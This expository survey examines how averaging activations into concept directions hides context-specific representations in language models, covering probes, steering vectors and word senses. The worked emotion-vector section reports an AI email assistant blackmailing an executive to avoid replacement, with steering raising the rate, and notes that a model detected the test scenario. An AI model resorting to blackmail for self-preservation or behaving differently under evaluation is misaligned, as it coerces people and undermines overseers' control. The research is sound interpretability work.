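# Context-averaged and context-specific representations in language models: what averaging hides

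## What is averaged when researchers estimate a concept direction?

A concept direction is a single vector that researchers use to represent a concept, such as fear or deception, inside a large language model. They usually estimate it by running the model on many texts that involve the concept, recording the numbers it computes, and averaging them. They can use the direction to detect the concept in new text, or add it to the model's internal state to change what the model writes. The method takes little compute and often works. But it averages across texts that may have little in common beyond the concept, and a model may represent fear in a ghost story differently from fear in a message from a frightened user.

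### Activations and context

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the value of that vector at one layer and one position. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model used repeatedly in this research, has 32 layers, and each of its activations is a list of 4,096 numbers. At the first layer, the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that by the last layer, a single matrix multiplication turns the residual stream into scores for the next token.

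The layers in between bring in information from earlier in the text, so the same word gets a different activation in every context. Older word-embedding methods gave each word one fixed vector. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives the example of "sharp", which would have the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Context here means everything before or around a token that can change how the model processes it, including topic, format, instructions and earlier turns of a conversation.

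An experiment in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect clearly. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 two versions of a message about a marriage. In one version things had been "really hard" lately, in the other "really good", and both continued with the same sentence about an anniversary party. Over that shared sentence, how strongly the early layers represented happiness hardly differed between the two versions, but the late layers kept a substantial difference.

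So there is no such thing as *the* activation for a word. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, who needed one vector for each of 5,000 nouns, tried four ways around this. Three of them put the word into a single fixed prompt, such as "What is the meaning of the word…?", and used the activation it produced. The fourth was to find 50 natural sentences containing the word and average:

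$$e(w) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} h(w, c_i)$$

where $h(w, c_i)$ is the activation of word $w$ in sentence $c_i$. This is context-averaging in its most literal form.

### The standard recipe

Activations from almost any text share a large common component, which a plain average includes. Most researchers therefore subtract a second average, taken over texts without the concept.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, follow the recipe for deception. They start by building contrasting prompts from 306 true facts. Each fact appears twice, once under an instruction that the assistant is honest and once under an instruction that it is deceptive. In both cases the assistant's answer is the same true statement with its last five words cut off, so that it could still end truthfully or not. They then run the model and record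 activations, but only on the truncated answer, which in their printed example is 7 tokens out of 56. The instruction itself contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", and a detector with access to it would have nothing to learn. Finally they average within each group and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

Here $P$ is the set of $n_+$ examples with the concept, $N$ is the set of $n_-$ examples without it, and $v$ is the difference in means. Whatever the two groups have in common on average cancels in the subtraction.

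The difference between the two groups' means approximately isolates the concept when everything else has a similar mean in both groups (*One Token Can Be Enough*, 2026). In practice, the groups often also differ in length, syntax or answer format, and the vector includes those differences too (*AutoLexSteer*, 2026).

Vectors with the same name can also involve quite different amounts of averaging. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) contrasts Activation Addition, which subtracts one prompt's activations from another's, with Contrastive Activation Addition, which uses many pairs of prompts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a single prompt ("Tell me about…") for the concept and averages only the baseline, over 100 unrelated words. Researchers commonly compute a candidate vector for every layer and token position, then keep one. According to *High-Dimensional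 Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), they often keep the one with the strongest or most interpretable effect on behaviour.

### A worked case: 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues applied the recipe to emotions on a large scale. They listed 171 emotion words and had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels each emotion. For each emotion, it wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 in total. Topics included a neighbour who wants to install a fence and a tenant who receives an eviction notice. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms.

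For each story, the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged the results over all stories for that emotion, then subtracted the mean across emotions. The baseline for "desperate" is therefore the average emotional story, not an opposite emotion. Finally, they recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main directions along which those activations varied (enough to cover half the variance), and removed these directions from the emotion vectors.

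The result is one vector $v$ per emotion per layer. One of its two uses is as a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations. The probe scores a new activation $h$ by the dot product $v^\top h$, which is large when $h$ points the same way as $v$. The scores were sensible on text quite unlike the stories. In a message where a user reported taking Tylenol and feeling great, changing only the dose from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg raised the "terrified" score in late layers.

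To use $v$ as a steering vector, researchers replace $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model runs, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and a negative value reverses the direction. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this in a scenario where the model plays a company's email assistant. The assistant learns that a new system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the length of a typical activation, raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. They used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished model recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, reproduced the main detection results for all 171 emotions on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

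It is less clear what these vectors represent. Barenholtz reran the detection test for twelve emotions using fixed word vectors averaged over each story, which discards word order. The AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was between 0.84 and 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing. Much of the detection could therefore depend on vocabulary common to stories about the same emotion. However, the test used new stories from a different model, so it is not a strict replication, and fixed word vectors cannot explain the steering results.

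Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, raises an objection that does apply to the steering results. The desperate people in the stories also have few options left, so the vector may track their situation more than their feeling. Averaging over 100 topics doesn't rule this out, because it removes details specific to one topic, such as fences or eviction notices, but keeps anything that nearly all the desperation stories share, even if it isn't desperation.

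### Probes that take no mean

Many probes come from logistic regression instead. The researcher looks for a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$\Pr(\text{concept} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

matches the labels as closely as possible over all the examples together. Nothing in this procedure computes an average, but it pools contexts all the same, since a single $w$ has to serve every one of them.

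Logistic regression is also closely tied to the group means. *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* (2014) notes that, for a given set of activations, the labels affect the fit only through the number of positive examples and their mean. The fitted $w$ always lies within 90 degrees of the difference in means, provided the means differ. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (the table of how the coordinates vary together), the ideal solution is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the group means. This is the difference in means, turned away from directions along which examples vary widely within each group. Real probes only approximate this solution, because researchers usually have fewer examples than the activation has coordinates.

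The correction helps with detection but can make steering worse. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe a filter, the direction from which the concept is easiest to read, and the difference in means a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a continuous family of directions between the two and tested it on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was, as they predicted, either the best direction for probing or one further toward the difference in means. Bajwa and Poesio found the same split between probing and steering for deception and awareness of high stakes, but the reverse for sycophancy, which they attributed partly to the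 data.

Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), found that difference in means classified true and false statements about as accurately as other probes and had more causal influence on the model's output. It also seems to depend less on the particular sample. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares directions estimated from different halves of the topics. On English text in four models, agreement ran from 0.46 to 0.79 for difference in means and from 0.14 to 0.37 for logistic weights. The choice of layers favoured difference in means, so the true gap may be smaller.

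Pooling more varied contexts also doesn't guarantee a more general probe. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on dialogues in which a character expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. On held-out dialogues, the probe identified the correct emotion from 15 options 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the setting, compared with 7% by chance. On ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little discernible emotional content.

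### Averages over prompts, tokens and Jacobians

Averaging over prompts is different from averaging over the tokens of a single text, which researchers call pooling. Pooling turns the many activations of one response into one vector or one score. The emotion vectors involve both kinds of averaging, first over the tokens of a story and then over stories. Some probes skip pooling and use only the last token. That token's activation still carries information from earlier ones, because, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) observes, each activation contains information from the tokens before it in compressed form. If a long document contains one harmful paragraph, a weighted average over all its tokens can dilute the signal, so *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) proposes taking the highest-scoring token instead.

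Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary comparison between an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE), which handles one token position at a time, and one trained on activations averaged over a whole conversational turn. An SAE is a network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary, without choosing the concepts beforehand. For a turn in which the assistant wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9, the ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. A judge model identified the correct turn out of ten 95% of the time from per-token features and 74% of the time from averaged features, but it chose the averaged features as the better description of the turn in 77%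 of comparisons.

The Jacobian lens, a method for reading activations as words, averages a different quantity, the Jacobian, which is a matrix that describes how a small change in one vector affects a later one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages Jacobians over a thousand prompts and many token positions. The activation being read can still come from a single prompt.

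Per-instance attribution is at the opposite end from all of these. It includes any method that assigns the causes of one output on one prompt to tokens, activations or features. For example, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) rewrites an entire model as a linear system that is equivalent for one input. Researchers can also combine the approaches. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) estimates a difference in means from 10,000 examples, then uses that direction as the target of an attribution method.

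### The assumption behind a single direction

Papers that estimate a concept direction by averaging seldom state their assumptions, but *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) does. It treats the difference between the two prompts in each contrasting pair as a noisy sample scattered around one true direction. If this assumption holds, the scatter can be ignored, and adding up the differences, each scaled to the same length, gives the best estimate of the direction.

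The emotion study suggests that one averaged vector may not fairly summarize every context. In dialogues, Sofroniew and colleagues found one vector for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other party's, and for the same emotion the two were nearly at right angles. The vectors from the stories were more similar to the speaker's. A "fear" vector averaged over stories may therefore capture little of the fear that one speaker's words imply the other feels, and the averaging procedure would not have revealed this gap.

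## What does an average keep and what does it cancel?

A "fear" vector averaged over many stories mixes the different ways a model represents fear in them. A representation shows up more strongly in the average when it occurs often in the sample, and more weakly when others point in opposing directions. The average can also include differences between the stories that have nothing to do with fear.

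### The mixture and the confound

Suppose the texts fall into contexts, such as ghost stories, medical emergencies and job interviews. For each context $c$, let $m_c$ be the mean activation on texts without the concept (the context's baseline), and let $d_c$ be the difference the concept makes there. The mean activation with the concept is then $m_c + d_c$. Let $p(c\mid 1)$ be the share of context $c$ among the examples with the concept, and $p(c\mid 0)$ its share among the examples without it. Each group's mean is the average of its context means, weighted by these shares, so the difference in means is

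$$v = \sum_c p(c\mid 1)\,(m_c + d_c) \;-\; \sum_c p(c\mid 0)\, m_c$$

and collecting terms gives

$$v = \sum_c p(c\mid 1)\, d_c \;+\; \sum_c \big[p(c\mid 1) - p(c\mid 0)\big]\, m_c$$

The first sum is a weighted average of the concept directions in the different contexts. Each context's weight is its share of the researcher's sample, which may be quite different from its share in real use.

The second sum is a confound. It vanishes if each context supplies the same share of the examples with the concept as of those without it. With only two contexts, A and B, it equals $[p(A\mid 1) - p(A\mid 0)](m_A - m_B)$. If A supplies 60% of the examples with the concept and 40% of those without it, a fifth of the gap between the two baselines ends up in the vector. If that gap is five times as long as the concept's own effect, the confound is as long as the effect. Even if the model did not represent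 the concept at all, and every $d_c$ were zero, the confound would remain and $v$ would point from context B towards context A.

Contrasting pairs remove this term by design. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception prompts, for example, each fact makes up the same share of both groups, so its baseline cancels. But pairing balances only what the researcher matches across the pair. Anything that always accompanies the concept, such as the lack of options that Peiris suspects in the desperation stories, is part of $d_c$, and more pairs of the same kind will not remove it.

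### A rare mode at a right angle

The remaining examples assume balanced groups, so that only the mixture matters. Call a group of contexts in which the model represents the concept in the same way a mode. Suppose 95% of the examples belong to one mode and 5% to another, and the two concept directions have length 1 and are at right angles. In coordinates along these two directions, the average is $(0.95, 0.05)$, with a length of 0.951. Its cosine with the common direction is $0.95/0.951 = 0.999$, and its cosine with the rare one is $0.05/0.951 = 0.053$. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.)

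As a probe, this vector responds 19 times as strongly to the concept in the common mode as in the rare one. A test on the same mixture of examples would barely show this difference. If the probe ranked every common-mode positive above every negative, but ranked rare-mode positives no better than chance, its AUC would still be $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.975$.

The average works worse for steering. In the rare mode, an activation without the concept starts one unit away from where the concept would put it. Adding the average moves it 0.95 units in an irrelevant direction and only 0.05 units in the right one, so it ends up farther away, at 1.34 units.

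The average still keeps the rare direction, though, with a weight of 0.05. If the sample had equal numbers from both modes, its average would have a cosine of 0.71 with each mode's direction.

### Opposite directions

Suppose the concept moves activations by a vector $u$ in 60% of cases and by $-u$ in the other 40%. The average is $0.6u - 0.4u = 0.2u$, which is a fifth as long as $u$ and points the wrong way for 40% of cases. The short length is a warning sign, but it is easily lost because researchers often rescale a vector before using it. Sofroniew and colleagues, for instance, set steering strength relative to the length of a typical activation.

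Reversals like this occur in real models. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark plotted activations for statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for the two forms, but in the 70-billion-parameter version the directions agreed. The directions also changed across the smaller model's layers. For statements about which country a city is in and their negations, they were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally the same in later layers. The plots show only the two directions along which activations vary most, so both forms could have shared a less prominent direction for truth even where the plotted directions differed.

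Their explanation also shows why a researcher may want cancellation. Close association between words, such as "Beijing" and "China", goes with truth in plain statements ("Beijing is in China") and with falsehood in negated ones ("Beijing is not in China"). If the vector $t$ is the effect of truth and $s$ the effect of association, the difference between true and false is $t + s$ for plain statements and $t - s$ for negated ones. These differences point in nearly opposite directions when $s$ is much longer than $t$, and are at right angles when $s$ and $t$ are equally long. Averaging over equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels $s$ and leaves $t$, whereas a researcher who used only plain statements would mistake $t + s$ for the effect of truth.

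Averaging keeps what the contexts have in common and cancels what changes sign between them. This helps if the part that changes sign is a side effect, such as association. If it is the concept itself, averaging removes what the researcher wanted to capture. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the researcher has to know something about the contexts to tell which one applies.

### One direction, two baselines

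A direction can be right in every context and still fail as a detector. Suppose the concept always adds 2 to the probe's score, but the baseline score is 0 in context A and 3 in context B:

| | Without the concept | With the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Context A | 0 | 2 |
| Context B | 3 | 5 |

A threshold of 1 works perfectly in A but flags everything in B, while a threshold of 4 works perfectly in B but misses every case in A. No single threshold classifies more than three of the four groups correctly. The AUC is 1 within each context but 0.75 overall if the groups are equally large. Steering doesn't use a threshold, so adding the vector would work equally well in both contexts.

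### What the length of an average reveals

The shrinkage in the case of opposite directions follows from a general identity. Take $n$ vectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$ of length 1, such as the rescaled differences from $n$ pairs of prompts, and let $\bar u$ be their mean. Its squared length is

$$\lVert \bar u \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} u_i^\top u_j$$

The $n$ terms with $i = j$ each equal 1. The other $n(n-1)$ terms are cosines between different vectors, and if their average is $\bar c$, then

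$$\lVert \bar u \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar c$$

If all the vectors point in the same direction, the mean has length 1. If they are unrelated, so that $\bar c = 0$, it has length $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.1 for a hundred vectors. The length of the mean equals the average cosine between the individual vectors and their mean. This average measures how much the vectors agree, and it varies widely between behaviours.

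For large samples, the 60/40 split gives $\bar c = 0.04$ and a length of 0.2. The 95/5 split gives $\bar c = 0.905$ and a length of 0.951, nearly the same as under complete agreement. The length therefore shows when two large modes conflict, but it doesn't show when the average misses a small mode.

A short mean also doesn't prove that contexts conflict. Suppose every difference is the same true direction plus a large random component, and has a cosine of 0.2 with the true direction. The average pairwise cosine is again 0.04 and the length again 0.2, but here the mean is the right vector for every input, because only the random components cancel. The identity measures how much the examples disagree, whether the cause is random scatter or a real reversal.

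### Noise and the case for pooling

If the disagreement is random scatter, averaging reduces it. Each difference is then $d + \varepsilon_i$, where $d$ is the true direction and the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and average to zero. The error in the mean of $n$ differences falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many examples. In the case just described, the cosine with the true direction is 0.2 for one difference, about 0.90 for the mean of 100, and about 0.98 for the mean of 600.

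Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly real steering vectors stabilise as more pairs are averaged. The experiment used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of two-choice questions, each dataset about one behaviour or attitude. It compared vectors from random subsets of a dataset with the vector from all 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures are somewhat high because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs. Vectors stabilised faster in datasets where the individual difference vectors agreed better, as the noise model predicts.

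More data removes only the noise, though. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from the same questions using seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer. With 200 to 500 training examples, drawing a new sample hardly changed a vector (cosine above 0.99). But the cosines between vectors from different formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Part of this difference arises because some formats record the activation at the answer and others just before it. The formats also steered about equally well on average, so a different direction isn't necessarily a worse one. Still, each vector was a very precise estimate of its own format's average, so more sampling would not have brought the vectors together.

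This leads to a trade-off. Suppose a context has $n_c$ of the $N$ examples, and the noise in one example has an expected squared length of $\sigma^2$. The expected squared errors of the two possible estimates of $d_c$ are

$$\text{context alone: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n_c} \qquad\qquad \text{pooled: } \frac{\sigma^2}{N} + \lVert v - d_c \rVert^2$$

Pooling reduces the noise but adds a fixed error, the distance between the mixture and the context's own direction. Suppose the rare mode has 20 of 400 pairs, with the noise level from the example above. A vector from those 20 pairs alone has a cosine of about 0.67 with the rare direction, against 0.05 for the pooled vector. If the rare direction were only 30 degrees from the common one, the pooled vector's cosine would be about 0.85, while the 20-pair vector's would still be 0.67. Pooling is therefore better for a small context that differs modestly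 from the rest, but worse for one that differs completely. The comparison also assumes that the researcher can identify the 20 unusual pairs, which is often difficult.

### When is the difference in means the best direction?

With unlimited data the noise disappears, but the difference in means $v$ may still not be the best direction. For detection, the best direction depends on how the activations $h$ scatter within each group. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, no score has a higher AUC than the covariance-corrected one, $v^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$. If the scatter is equal in all directions, this score is proportional to $v^\top h$, so the difference in means is optimal. Otherwise, a researcher can first whiten the activations by multiplying them by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which makes the scatter equal in all directions. The difference in means of the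 whitened activations is then optimal.

Equal scatter is sufficient for the two directions to coincide, but not necessary. A lemma in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* shows that they coincide exactly when $v$ is an eigenvector of the scatter matrix, meaning that multiplying $v$ by the matrix does not change its direction. The lemma also shows that the cosine between them is at least the smallest scatter divided by the largest. This bound is weak, since it guarantees a cosine of only 0.01 when the largest scatter is 100 times the smallest.

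Differences between contexts are one source of unequal scatter. The earlier example of two contexts with different baselines shows this if each activation has a second coordinate. The baseline is $(0,0)$ in A and $(3,3)$ in B, and the concept adds $(2,0)$ in both. The difference in means is $(2,0)$, so a probe along it uses only the first coordinate, and no single threshold works in both contexts. But the first coordinate minus the second is 0 without the concept and 2 with it in both contexts, so one threshold works for both. Whitening turns the probe towards this direction, $(1,-1)$, because the baselines scatter along $(1,1)$. For steering, $(2,0)$ is still the right vector because it is the change the concept makes, so differences between contexts can make the best probe differ from the best steering vector.

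The correction depends on new contexts shifting the baseline the same way the sampled contexts do. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply it only to data from the training distribution.

The benefit of this correction seems to vary widely. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, Sadeghi and Becker measured AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 for the best corrected direction and 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference in means. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) applies a similar correction to harmful and safe prompts, because prompts with the same label differ in length, wording and style. In that study, the correction raised F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses, by only 0.5 to 0.8 points. Perhaps harmful and safe prompts are so far apart that the exact direction matters little.

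For steering, the case for the plain mean needs fewer assumptions; in particular, the distributions need not be normal. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that adding the mean difference to activations without the concept brings them closer, in mean squared distance, to their paired activations with the concept than adding any other fixed vector would. The paper notes that this holds on average, not necessarily for each sample. The best fixed vector may also still be a bad one: in the case of opposite directions, the optimal vector $0.2u$ leaves 96% of the original squared distance.

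EleutherAI, a research group, proved a different result for cases where the labels are noisy or don't quite match the model's own concept. Suppose the model represents the concept with an unknown linear score $\beta^\top h$. The only assumption is that this score, plus a suitable constant, predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess would. Then $\beta^\top v$ must be positive, where $v$ is the difference in means, so adding $v$ raises the score. Any other direction has a component at right angles to $v$, and for some $\beta$ that satisfies the assumption, that component lowers the score by an arbitrarily large amount. The difference in means is therefore the safest choice when $\beta$ is unknown.

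This is probably the best theoretical argument for averaging, because it requires so few assumptions about the data. It does assume that the same $\beta$ applies in every context. If the model reads the concept in opposite ways in two contexts, the guarantee covers the pooled data but not the less common context, where $v$ pushes the wrong way.

### Word senses in a single vector

Researchers came across the same mixture in older word embeddings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what the vector for "tie" contains, given that the word can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. They imagined labelling every occurrence of a word with its sense and training a separate vector for each sense. For a word $w$ with two senses that occur $f_1$ and $f_2$ times, they showed that

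$$v_w \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\, v_{s_1} + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\, v_{s_2}$$

This is the first sum in the formula for the difference in means, with senses in place of contexts. The proof assumes a simple model of text in which the topic drifts slowly and a word is more likely when its vector is closer to the topic's vector. In that model, a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average of the vectors of the words around it, and an average over all occurrences can be split by sense.

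To test the formula, they merged random pairs of words into invented ambiguous words and retrained the vectors. With 1,000 pairs, the vectors trained with GloVe, a standard embedding method, had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with those the formula predicted. The average fell to 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

The average thus keeps both senses, but getting them out again is another matter. Infinitely many sets of vectors add up to the vector for "tie", even if one knows the weights. Arora and colleagues got around this by decomposing the whole vocabulary at once, with a method called sparse coding:

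$$v_w = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_{w,j} A_j + \eta_w$$

Here the $A_j$ are a common set of about 2,000 components used for all words, each word has at most five nonzero coefficients $\alpha_{w,j}$, and $\eta_w$ is an error term. The clothing component of "tie" can be identified because it also appears in "trousers" and "blouse".

Recovery therefore requires many vectors built from a much smaller set of components, with only a few components in each. A sense must also be common enough for its weighted component to stand out from the error. For "tie", the method found one component about clothing, two about sports results, one about electrical wiring and, apparently by mistake, one about opera singers. The last one or two components were often wrong, and allowing more than five per word mostly added noise.

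A researcher with a single concept vector cannot do any of this, because identifying the components requires other vectors. Sparse autoencoders use the same idea but decompose individual activations, before any averaging across texts.

Mixed senses also seem to matter in current models. Schiekiera and colleagues tested whether nouns with similar vectors were also ones the model picked as related. In early and middle layers, the correlation was 0.31 for vectors averaged over 50 sentences per noun and 0.47 for vectors from a single fixed prompt. They suggest that averaging mixed senses and topics. The fixed prompts resemble the word-picking task more closely than natural sentences do, which could explain part of the gap. But the averaged vectors also matched FastText, a set of fixed word vectors that involve no prompt, less well than the single-prompt vectors did (0.15 against 0.21).

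## How far does context move the representation of a concept?

An average over contexts loses less when a concept's direction changes less between them. Researchers have measured this change for words, tasks, an assistant persona and truth. Context moved all of these representations considerably, though part of each usually stayed the same.

### Words in natural sentences

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied words that English uses both as nouns and as verbs, such as "walk". If $M(i,c)$ is the mean activation of word $i$ in grammatical class $c$, it can be split into four parts:

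$$M(i,c) = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_c + \gamma_{ic}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_i$ is shared by all uses of word $i$, $\beta_c$ is shared by all nouns or all verbs, and $\gamma_{ic}$ is specific to word $i$ in class $c$. The rest of a single occurrence's representation comes from its sentence.

In six small models, with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the sentence accounted for 56% to 72% of the variation in activations, the word for 19% to 38%, the class for 1% to 3%, and the combination of word and class for 2% to 8%. These ranges include a second comparison, between nouns as subjects and nouns as objects. Averaging over a word's occurrences therefore discards more than half of the variation. Much of the discarded variation may have little to do with the word's meaning, since an activation also carries information about the rest of the sentence and what might come next.

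The small $\gamma$ term matters more for concept directions. The $\gamma$ terms cancel out of the difference in means between verb and noun uses, averaged over words. But for nouns and verbs, $\gamma$ was larger than $\beta$, so most of the difference between a word's noun and verb uses was specific to that word. Houghton and colleagues removed the common noun–verb direction from every activation in the largest model of each family. Probes fitted to one word at a time could still distinguish its noun uses from its verb uses 90% to 94% of the time, against 50% by chance.

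### Words under controlled framings

Natural sentences differ in many ways at once. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, used fixed templates instead. They studied 23 base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, from six families. For about 1,000 words, they compared a neutral template ("Thinking of the following concept: …") with five that emphasised the word's category, sensory properties, typical situation, emotional associations or general knowledge about it. The displacement of word $w$ under framing $\tau$ is

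$$\phi(w,\tau) = r(w,\tau) - r(w,\tau_0)$$

where $r$ is the word's activation and $\tau_0$ is the neutral template. The displacements of all the words under one framing form what the paper calls a vector field, with an arrow attached to each word.

If a framing moved every word by the same vector, that displacement would cancel in a difference in means between two groups of words. In the earlier notation, the framing would change the baseline $m_c$ but not the concept's effect $d_c$. So the important question is how much the displacement varies from word to word.

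Hu and colleagues measured this at three depths in four of the models. The leading component, the direction along which the arrows vary most, explained only 7% to 15% of their variance, so the differences between words are spread over many directions. This figure does not rule out a large displacement common to all words, because variance is measured around the mean. Such a displacement does exist, since the mean squared angle between a word's arrow and the average arrow was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians. This corresponds to a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees, compared with about 90 degrees for unrelated arrows.

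So a single vector captures a good part of a framing's effect but misses a substantial part. LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, found a similar result for whole prompts. They put one fixed instruction before many inputs, averaged the change in the final activation, and added this average to the activations of inputs without the instruction. In the best case, the average had a cosine of 0.80 with the individual changes (an angle of 37 degrees) and left an error 59% as large as the changes. In the worst case, an instruction to judge whether a prompt was malicious, the error was 97% as large.

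The remainder also doesn't look random. Hu and colleagues found that the arrows of abstract words deviated more from the average direction than those of concrete words, with rank correlations between concreteness and deviation of −0.21 to −0.41. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less far. The pattern also carried over between models. To predict how a word would move in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the researchers averaged how other words moved there, giving more weight to words that moved like it in Qwen2.5-7B. These predictions matched the word-specific part of the movement better than predictions with shuffled weights, which were close to useless.

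Much of the disagreement seems to depend on the word's meaning, so more examples of the same mixture would not remove it. However, the templates are artificial, and a word's activation may change without changing how the model uses the word.

### What a corpus average can predict

Context reaches an activation mainly through attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. At each position, a head gives the tokens so far weights that add up to 1, computes a vector from each token's activation, and adds the weighted sum to the residual stream. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, asked how much of this survives if each head uses average weights. Their estimate of what a head adds, on average, to the activation of token $s$ is

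$$\hat z_s = \sum_t P_{st}\, v(c_t)$$

where $P_{st}$ is the average weight that $s$ gives to token $t$ over a large body of text, $c_t$ is the mean activation of $t$, and $v$ is the head's own rule for turning activations into vectors. They call this a mean field, after the method in physics that replaces many individual interactions with their average.

They started from each token's fixed input vector and applied the estimate layer by layer, together with the rest of the model's computation, without running the model on any text. They then compared the results with the true mean activations of the 1,000 most common tokens. After centring, the average cosine was 0.91 in GPT-2, 0.83 in Gemma-2 2B and 0.82 in Qwen-3-14B. Running each token through the model with no context gave lower cosines of 0.80, 0.69 and 0.52. Predictions were worse for two Llama models, mainly because other parts of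 the network respond less linearly in those models.

Average attention thus predicts average activations quite well. That doesn't mean it can replace real attention on a particular text. To test this, Adler and colleagues built a version that takes into account which tokens are present in a text $X$, but not their order:

$$\hat z_{sX} = \sum_{t \in X} \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}}\, \mu_t$$

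Here $W_{st}$ is the average weight that $s$ gives to $t$ when $t$ is present, and $\mu_t$ is the average vector that the head reads from $t$. This form assumes that no token occurs twice. They replaced the output of every head with this expression in three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at 19 points during training. They did so wherever the current token was among the 1,000 most common, which was 65% of positions.

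Up to about training step 100, the substitution made almost no difference to how well the models predicted the next token. They were already learning rapidly, but only from which tokens occurred, not from their order. The substitution began to worsen predictions around step 128, and its effect rose sharply through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, so their output depends on the order of tokens in the particular text. By the end of training, the larger models predicted text better than the smaller ones when both used real attention, but about equally well when both used average attention. The larger models' advantage apparently came from context-specific computation.

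The cosine between a head's real output and its mean-field estimate gives a measure of this computation on a single prompt:

$$D_{sX} = 1 - \cos(z_{sX}, \hat z_{sX})$$

The deviation $D$ tends to be larger on prompts that require the model to learn more from examples in the prompt, though syntax and token position can also raise it. One source of deviation is a correlation between where a head attends and the content at those positions. Leaving out this correlation when predicting mean activations lowers cosine similarity by at most about 0.005 per layer. An average can therefore fit other averages almost perfectly while omitting something the model depends on.

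### The same task in different formats

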